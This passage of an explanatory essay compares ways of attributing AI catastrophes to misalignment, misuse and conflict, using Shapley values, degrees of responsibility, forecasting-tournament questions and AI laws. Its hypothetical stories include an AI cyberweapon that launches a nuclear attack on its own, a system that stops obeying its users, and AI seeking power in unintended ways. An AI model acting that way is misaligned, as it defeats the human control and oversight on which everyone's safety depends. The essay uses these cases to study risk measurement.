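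The same happens with two routes, which get half each. In the running example, the Shapley values are therefore 4.17 for misalignment, 3.17 for misuse and 2.67 for conflict in both versions, but removing misalignment would avert 7 points in one version and 2 in the other. A government that saw only the Shapley values could not tell whether an alignment programme would prevent most catastrophes or only a fifth of them.

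The reason becomes clearer if the forecaster removes the routes from the whole table one after another, in each possible order. These are the points averted at each removal if every route was necessary:

| Order of removal | Misalignment | Misuse | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, misuse, conflict | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Misalignment, conflict, misuse | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Misuse, misalignment, conflict | 3 | 6 | 1 |
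| Misuse, conflict, misalignment | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Conflict, misalignment, misuse | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Conflict, misuse, misalignment | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 4.17 | 3.17 | 2.67 |

Each row matches one of the six possible priority rules, so the Shapley value is also the average of the results under those rules. If each route was sufficient on its own, the figures for each order swap with those for the reverse order, so the average stays the same.

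The Shapley value differs from equal shares when the routes contribute differently. Suppose, as before, that the first outbreak in story (d) would have been catastrophic by itself. Misalignment then adds nothing to any set of routes in that story, so conflict and misuse get 1 point each. The totals become misalignment 3.5, misuse 3.5 and conflict 3. This extra accuracy requires the forecaster to judge what would have happened under each of the six smaller sets of routes in every three-route story, because only the full set actually occurred.

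Even unequal shares can hide whether a cause was necessary. In one case that Ferey and Dehez discuss, three firms pour chemicals into a fish pond, and the fish die if the total exceeds 75 units. One firm pours in 50 units and the others 30 each, so the fish would have lived without the largest polluter. In another case, a bridge collapses under 16 units or more when a train weighing 10 crosses it. One person has left 6 units on the bridge and two others have left 3 each, so it would have collapsed even without the 6-unit load. In both cases, the Shapley value is two thirds for the largest contributor and a sixth for each of the others.

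### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that does separate these cases. It extends the formal definition of causation by Halpern and Pearl described earlier:

**degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k)**

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. Something that was not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so k is 5 and each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

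If three routes were all necessary, each has a degree of 1. If each was sufficient, a route would be decisive only if the other two were removed, so each has a degree of 1/3. The table shows these degrees multiplied by the points in the running example and compares the results with the other measures.

| Measure | Each route was necessary | Each route was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4.17, 3.17, 2.67 | 4.17, 3.17, 2.67 |
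| Degree of responsibility | 7, 6, 5 | 4.17, 3.17, 2.67 |
| Avertable share | 7, 6, 5 | 2, 1, 1 |

*(Figures are for misalignment, misuse and conflict, in that order.)*

The degrees need not add up to 1, so they can't be used as shares of a total. They also overstate what removing one route would achieve when several were each sufficient. But they show how much else would have to change before removing that route would prevent the catastrophe. Chockler and Halpern connect the measure to fault tolerance in engineering, where a system is safer if no single component has a high degree of responsibility for keeping it working. For a catastrophe, low degrees make prevention harder, because a programme against one route can't succeed without progress on the others.

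In the pond, the largest polluter has a degree of 1 and the others 1/2. On the bridge, all three people have a degree of 1/2, because removing one other load would make any of them decisive. The degrees therefore show that the largest polluter was necessary and the heaviest load was not. But the 6-unit load, which could have brought down the bridge by itself, has the same degree as the 3-unit loads, which could not. The Shapley value does distinguish these loads, so each measure provides information that the other doesn't.

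The result also depends on which hypothetical changes the investigator allows. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the investigator may imagine that she does not throw and Billy still misses. If the investigator rules this out because Billy never misses, the investigator must instead imagine that Billy does not throw, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

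A forecaster is usually unsure how the routes would combine, but she can average over the possibilities. In story (d), misalignment's degree of responsibility is 1 if all three routes are necessary and 1/3 if each is sufficient. If she thinks these two cases are equally likely, its expected degree is 2/3. Chockler and Halpern define *degree of blame* as this kind of average, weighted by what a person believed before acting. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman who holds it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

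Chockler's *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people assign responsibility. That helps to explain what people mean by "responsibility", but a government may need a different figure to plan prevention.

### Can anyone divide up interacting causes?

All these methods assume that a division exists, or at least that it is worth making. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) rejects that assumption for causes that interact. He compares two ways of building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. For the same reason, he thinks it makes no sense to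 say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

Story (a) is like the second wall. The gang got the system into the power grids, and the system's own aims kept the grids down. The blackout does not divide into one amount that the gang produced and another that the misalignment produced.

Scientists often avoid the problem by studying variation. For example, they ask how much of the variation in people's heights is associated with differences in their genes. Lewontin objects that this is a different question, whose answer depends on the population. If everyone in a group has the same genes, genes explain none of the differences in height, however much they matter to growth. Similarly, if every advanced AI system were equally misaligned, misalignment would explain none of the differences in risk between them, even if it contributed to most catastrophes.

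Such figures also don't predict what an intervention would do. Even if a trait has a heritability of 1, meaning that genetic differences account for all its variation in a population, a simple change in the environment could still alter it completely. Lewontin accepts that the method can reveal how causes work in one special case, where their effects add up. Effects don't add up this way in catastrophes that need two routes at once, because each route alone produces nothing.

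Game theorists have a reply. Even if the events do not contain a natural division, a few reasonable conditions may leave only one acceptable division. In lecture slides titled *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state the standard result that only the Shapley value meets these four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same difference to every coalition get the same share.
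- Dummy player: someone whose presence makes no difference to any coalition gets nothing for it.
- Additivity: if two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

*Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) relies on results of this kind to call the Shapley value of a suitable game the "unique best way" to divide the compensation owed by companies that fixed prices. In the example of the mortar and the bricks, the same conditions would credit each man with half the wall.

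This answers the objection that any division must be arbitrary, if everyone accepts the conditions. Additivity is fairly easy to accept for a forecast, because it lets the forecaster work out shares story by story and then add them up. She could also replace additivity with a different condition, strong positivity, which *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows leads to the same result. Strong positivity roughly requires that a player who contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another get at least as large a share in the first.

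Efficiency, the requirement that the shares add up to the total, is harder to justify. It is essential when several companies have to pay one bill, but no fact about prevention requires it. Adopting it rules out avertable shares and degrees of responsibility, and so loses the information they give about which routes were necessary.

Symmetry is also a choice. It ignores who acted first and who intended harm, which both matter to many people who assign responsibility. Lawyers who want to account for fault can use the *weighted Shapley value*, which gives some players more weight than others. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that it matches a two-step process in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an American summary of the law on civil wrongs. The process apportions damage first by causation and then by responsibility.

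Once unequal weights are allowed, the conditions no longer select a single answer. In *How to Share Joint Liability*, Dehez and Ferey call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to its share of the damage. They show that weighted Shapley values produce acceptable judgments, and that a set of weights can be derived from any acceptable judgment. If two routes were both necessary and a court divided the damage 60 to 40, the weights would be 3 to 2. The court would still have to justify those weights, since the mathematics only makes them explicit.

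## The rules used in AI forecasts, surveys, laws and incident databases

Forecasters and lawmakers who deal with AI risk seldom assign each cause a share of a catastrophe. They usually write a short causal phrase, such as "proximate cause" or "materially contribute", and then decide whether a case fits it. In story (c), terrorists use an obedient AI system to attack a nuclear-armed country's early-warning network, and that country's government blames a rival state and starts a nuclear war. The phrases are hard to apply to this story because several human decisions separate the AI system from the deaths.

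### The nuclear question in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 80 experts. They made individual forecasts, argued about them in teams, and could then revise them.

One question was about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The organisers accepted nuclear weapons as either the direct or the "proximate" cause, and used the but-for test to define "proximate". Weapons that "could have failed unexpectedly without dramatically reducing the probability of the event" were not a proximate cause. The weapons also had to be substantially involved within the year before the event, which limited how far back anyone could trace the causal chain. Deaths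 from nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause) counted too. If reasonable people disagreed about a case, a panel of experts would decide.

This inclusive rule counts every catastrophe for which nuclear weapons were necessary or nearly so, whatever else contributed. Story (c) qualifies easily, no matter who deceived the government, because a war in which no warhead worked would probably not kill a tenth of humanity.

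The Forecasting Research Institute says it avoided the term "nuclear war" so that nobody would have to decide which uses of a weapon amount to war. The forecasts cover use by terrorists as well as states. They exclude the accidental detonation of a weapon, which the institute distinguishes from a deliberate launch after a false alarm. Story (c) is close to such a launch. The superforecasters' median of 4% by 2100 includes nuclear terrorism and wars in which AI played no part, so it is not an estimate for the conflict route as defined here.

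The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't put a number on "dramatically". This rarely matters for nuclear weapons, but it would matter a lot if someone applied the same test to AI, which comes earlier in the chain. Suppose the two states in story (c) were already so hostile that they had a 40% chance of nuclear war without the terrorists' attack. If the AI system had failed, the probability of war would have dropped from nearly 100% to 40%. Forecasters would disagree about whether that drop is dramatic.

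### One war under two questions

The tournament also had questions about AI, including one on the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The word "cause" leaves open whether an obedient tool used by terrorists would count. Under the failure test it would, at least if the two states were otherwise at peace, since the government would have had no reason to launch. The nuclear question has no exception for wars that AI helped to start, so the same war could count under both questions.

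The participants seem to have expected this overlap. Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI forecasts, written with the institute, lists nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the ways teams thought AI might cause a catastrophe. One team imagined a military cyberweapon trained to take over an enemy's control systems and start a nuclear war. After passing the test, it decides to prove itself in a real attack and launches one without telling anyone. In the terms used here, this is conflict followed by misalignment, and nuclear weapons cause the deaths.

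Other participants thought such cases unlikely because nobody would give an AI system control of nuclear weapons. That is a fair objection to the cyberweapon story, but it doesn't apply to story (c), where people keep control of the missiles.

### Why the published medians don't add up

The institute asked for the total probability of catastrophe separately, so readers can compare it with the sum of the individual risks. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100:

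| Source of the risk | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Non-anthropogenic risks (those without a human cause) | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the rows above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The sum is lower than the total here, though it should be higher if some events count twice. One possible reason is that the list is incomplete. For example, it has no row for a war fought without nuclear weapons. Another reason is that medians don't add up the way one person's probabilities do. The invented group below shows how large this effect can be.

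| | AI | Nuclear weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Second forecaster | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Third forecaster | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Suppose each forecaster believes that there are only two risks and that they never overlap, so each person's figures add up exactly. The medians for the two risks can still add up to 4% while the median total is 10%. The relationship between the sum, the total and the mean number of routes per catastrophe holds for each forecaster, but it can fail for a table of medians. The low sum in the tournament is therefore no evidence that participants treated the risks as non-overlapping.

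If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs anyway, the chance of a catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons or both lies between 4% and 6.13%. The lower figure would be right if every AI catastrophe also involved nuclear weapons, and the higher one if none did.

The pathogen figures are harder to combine with the rest because the institute collected them differently. Its funders worried that discussing the subject in detail might help someone do harm, so the main tournament left out a question about pathogens killing 10% of humanity. As *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains, the forecasts of catastrophic risk from pathogens come from surveys before and after the tournament, and only 73 superforecasters and 7 biorisk experts completed the second one. The tournament's own pathogen questions used a threshold of 1% of humanity, so they would count a pandemic that killed 3%, a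 death toll too low for a nuclear war to count as a catastrophe.

The experts' figures also come from two different groups. The median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 comes from 30 experts on AI, and the median of 8% for a nuclear one comes from 13 experts on nuclear weapons. Adding them to get 20% combines the beliefs of both groups, and may count wars like the one in story (c) twice.

The scoring method could not settle how participants should read the questions. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so for dates after 2030 the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. A participant who was unsure whether story (c) counted as an AI catastrophe therefore had a reason to guess how others would classify it, regardless of what the full wording implied.

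Later results don't show whether the superforecasters' 2.13% or the experts' 12% is the better estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those questions couldn't test how either group would classify a joint catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened.

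### A change of wording that looks like a change of belief

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070 and to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1%. The same people had earlier put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.225%. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' forecasts more than quadrupled under this assumption.

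However, the two questions also differ in that the earlier one concerned extinction caused by AI, while the later one, as quoted in the summary, mentioned extinction without naming a cause. If story (c) killed everyone, it would clearly count under the later question but only arguably under the earlier one. An engineered plague unrelated to AI would count only under the later one. Superforecasters in the main tournament had already put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, the same as the later figure.

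Most respondents probably assumed that the later question was still about AI, since it began with an assumption about AI. If so, the increase is real, but a reader can't separate the effect of that assumption from the effect of dropping the cause from the wording.

A forecasting question that doesn't mention a cause can be useful if forecasters answer it under two assumptions about AI, much as in the institute's biosecurity survey described earlier. For story (c), they could estimate the probability of a catastrophic nuclear war, first assuming that AI cannot break into early-warning networks and then assuming that it can. Nobody would have to decide whether AI "caused" any particular war, but forecasters would still have to avoid assuming other changes along with this one.

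### Estimates that count only disobedient AI

Hadshar lists the tournament's AI forecasts alongside older estimates from Metaculus (a forecasting website), a 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, and Joe Carlsmith. The forecasts and estimates are worded differently in ways that matter for joint cases.

| Estimate | What has to happen | Probability | Does story (c) count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% by 2100 | Yes, under a but-for test |
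| Metaculus | An AI "failure-mode" reduces the population by more than 10% | 3.99% by 2100 | Probably not, since the system did what its users wanted |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | "Superintelligent AI" kills a billion people | 5% by 2100 | Only if the terrorists' system was superintelligent |
| Carlsmith | AI systems seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects | About 14% by 2070 | No |

Carlsmith's figure is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

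- It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of advanced system (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80%).
- It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but are still attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the systems in use do seek power in such ways, doing damage on the scale of more than $1 trillion (65%).

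0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

Every catastrophe counted in this figure involves misalignment, so the figure works as an any-mention count for that route. Story (a) would count, even though a gang released the system. Story (c) would not, and Carlsmith could become far more worried about terrorists attacking warning networks without changing any of the four numbers. The threshold is also much lower than in the tournament, since a disaster can cost $1 trillion without killing a tenth of humanity. The gap between 14% and 2.13% is therefore a poor measure of how far Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree.

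### A survey that put war before misuse

In a study published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to judge how likely each of several scenarios was to have occurred. The scenarios were war, misuse and three involving misaligned systems, along with a category for anything else.

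The definitions included a partial priority rule. War covered conflicts between humans that developments in AI had made worse, provided the catastrophe would not have happened without those developments. Misuse excluded any misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI. A respondent who followed this wording would probably put story (c) under war. But the exclusion does not quite fit, because the terrorists attack before the war begins. A respondent could argue that the attack is still misuse that caused the catastrophe, and put the story under both headings.

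The wording was even less helpful for the other joint cases, such as story (d), which has features of war, misuse and misalignment. The researchers later acknowledged that mutual exclusivity was one of the survey's main limitations. They advised readers to treat the results only as signposts to the scenarios that respondents found most plausible. That seems right, because the shares reflect what respondents worried about at the time. Multiplying them by a current probability of catastrophe to get three route probabilities would be a mistake.

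### "Materially contribute" and "directly or indirectly"

Legislators, unlike forecasters, have to decide which risks a developer must manage or report. A single event can trigger duties for several companies, so the law doesn't need to divide the event into shares that sum to a total.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. "Materially contribute" is an inclusive phrase, and by itself it would probably cover story (c). But the law also requires the model to do at least one of three things:

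- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime such as murder if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Story (c) fits these conditions badly. The government already had its weapons and launched them itself, and it would be a stretch to say that a model helps to release a weapon by tricking somebody into firing it. The system obeys its users, so it doesn't evade their control. The case can therefore qualify only through the cyberattack. It does if the terrorists start the system and leave it to run on its own, but it may not if they supervise it closely, even though the war and the number of deaths would be the same. Story (a) is much easier to classify, because the system stops obeying the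 gang.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 had a more explicit rule about human decisions. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's model through one of a few means, including the use of a nuclear weapon. This wording fits story (c) better than California's does.

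However, the bill had a separate test for harm by an "intervening human actor". Such harm would count against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. In story (c), both the terrorists and the government intervene. A developer might foresee that some terrorist would try to misuse its model, but a court would probably hesitate to call a nuclear war a *probable* consequence of releasing it.

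The clause resembles Hart and Honoré's principle that causal responsibility stops at a deliberate human act, but it makes an exception for acts the developer should have foreseen. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the June version is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to developers' current duties.

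The European Union's AI Act has the broadest wording of the three. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms, such as a person's death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition sets no limit on the number of steps or human decisions between the incident and the harm. Story (c) would fit if the terrorists' use of the system counts as an incident. The attack on the warning network might qualify even before anyone fired a missile.

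The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would exclude the weapons in story (b), however directly they caused the deaths. A tally of serious incidents under the Act would therefore leave out much of the conflict route.

### Coding the cause in the MIT repository

In the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Slattery and colleagues record the entity that causes each risk, the intent and the timing. Coders choose exactly one level for each of these three factors.

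| Category | Levels | When coders use "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human, AI, other | The risk arises from human–AI interaction, or the description leaves the cause unclear |
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, other | The description leaves the intention unclear |
| Timing | Before deployment, after deployment, other | The risk occurs in both periods, or the description gives no clear time |

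Each risk gets only one code in each category, but the three codes together preserve more detail than a single label would. If a framework described story (c), a coder would probably choose "human", because the system only follows orders, and "after deployment". Intent is harder to code. The researchers call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The war is therefore intentional if the terrorists expected the government to retaliate against its rival, but not if they wanted only to blind the network. The government also has a goal, to defend itself, and the coding rule doesn't specify whose goal matters.

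The definition depends on what someone expected, so a known side effect also counts as intentional. Many of those cases would not be misuse as defined here.

Story (a) fits "other" under entity fairly well, because the blackout needs both the gang and a disobedient system. But none of the levels for intent is suitable. The gang expected a blackout, but not one that would continue after the system stopped obeying. "Other" is meant for descriptions that leave the intention unclear, while here both intentions are clear and conflict. The timing again depends on whether the coder dates the misalignment from training or from the attack.

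The repository's entries are hard to use as evidence about joint cases, mainly because its sources contain little about them. Slattery and colleagues found that existing frameworks rarely explain how human decisions and AI behaviour interact, even though many risks come from both. They coded 1,480 of the 1,725 risks by cause, and set aside 136 because the descriptions contained too little information. A low count of mixed cases could simply mean that those frameworks described one cause at a time.

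A second classification sorts the risks by type of harm, and its boundary between misuse and conflict differs from the one used here. Its category for malicious actors and misuse includes developing and using weapons, such as lethal autonomous weapons. A state's use of such weapons in war would therefore fall under misuse, while the convention adopted earlier counts it as conflict. Misuse figures from the two schemes would cover different sets of events, so they would not be directly comparable.

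Estimates of how serious the risks are now use the same kind of heading. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports experts' figures for several categories, assuming companies and other organisations stay on their current course. The figure is 21.5% for "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" and 21% for a category covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The first category also includes weapons development, cyber offence, deception and misalignment. Story (c) starts with a cyberattack and ends with nuclear weapons, so it could belong to either category. Adding the two figures would risk counting it twice, and neither is a separate estimate for misalignment or for misuse.

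### Which figures can be compared

The safest comparisons are between people who answered the same question. In the tournament, the nuclear experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 was twice the superforecasters' (8% against 4%), but their median for extinction was more than seven times as high (0.55% against 0.074%). The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict. This inference is reasonable because both groups had the same definition of a nuclear catastrophe, so they are unlikely to differ much because of attribution.

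The corresponding gap for AI, 12% against 2.13%, is less clearly a disagreement about risk. Both groups answered the same question, but it is easier to disagree about whether AI caused a war than about whether nuclear weapons did. If the AI experts tended to count cases like story (c) and the superforecasters did not, part of the gap would come from classifying cases differently. It would take many such cases to explain most of the nearly ten-point gap, so the groups probably do disagree about the risk itself.

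The same 88 superforecasters gave both figures, for the same date and the same number of deaths, so we can say that they thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI one. Hadshar also makes the stronger claim that the superforecasters consider AI "half as dangerous as nuclear weapons". But if 1 of the 4 percentage points for nuclear weapons came from wars that AI had started, AI would contribute to both figures, and making AI safe would reduce the nuclear figure too.

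The legal definitions and the repository can't supply a probability comparable to any of these. SB 53 applies to incidents with 51 deaths, while the tournament's threshold is now more than 800 million deaths. The laws and the repository are still useful for checking a forecaster's wording. Someone publishing a figure for misuse could apply her own definition to story (c), as above, and state whether the terrorists' attack, the government's retaliation or both make it count as misuse.
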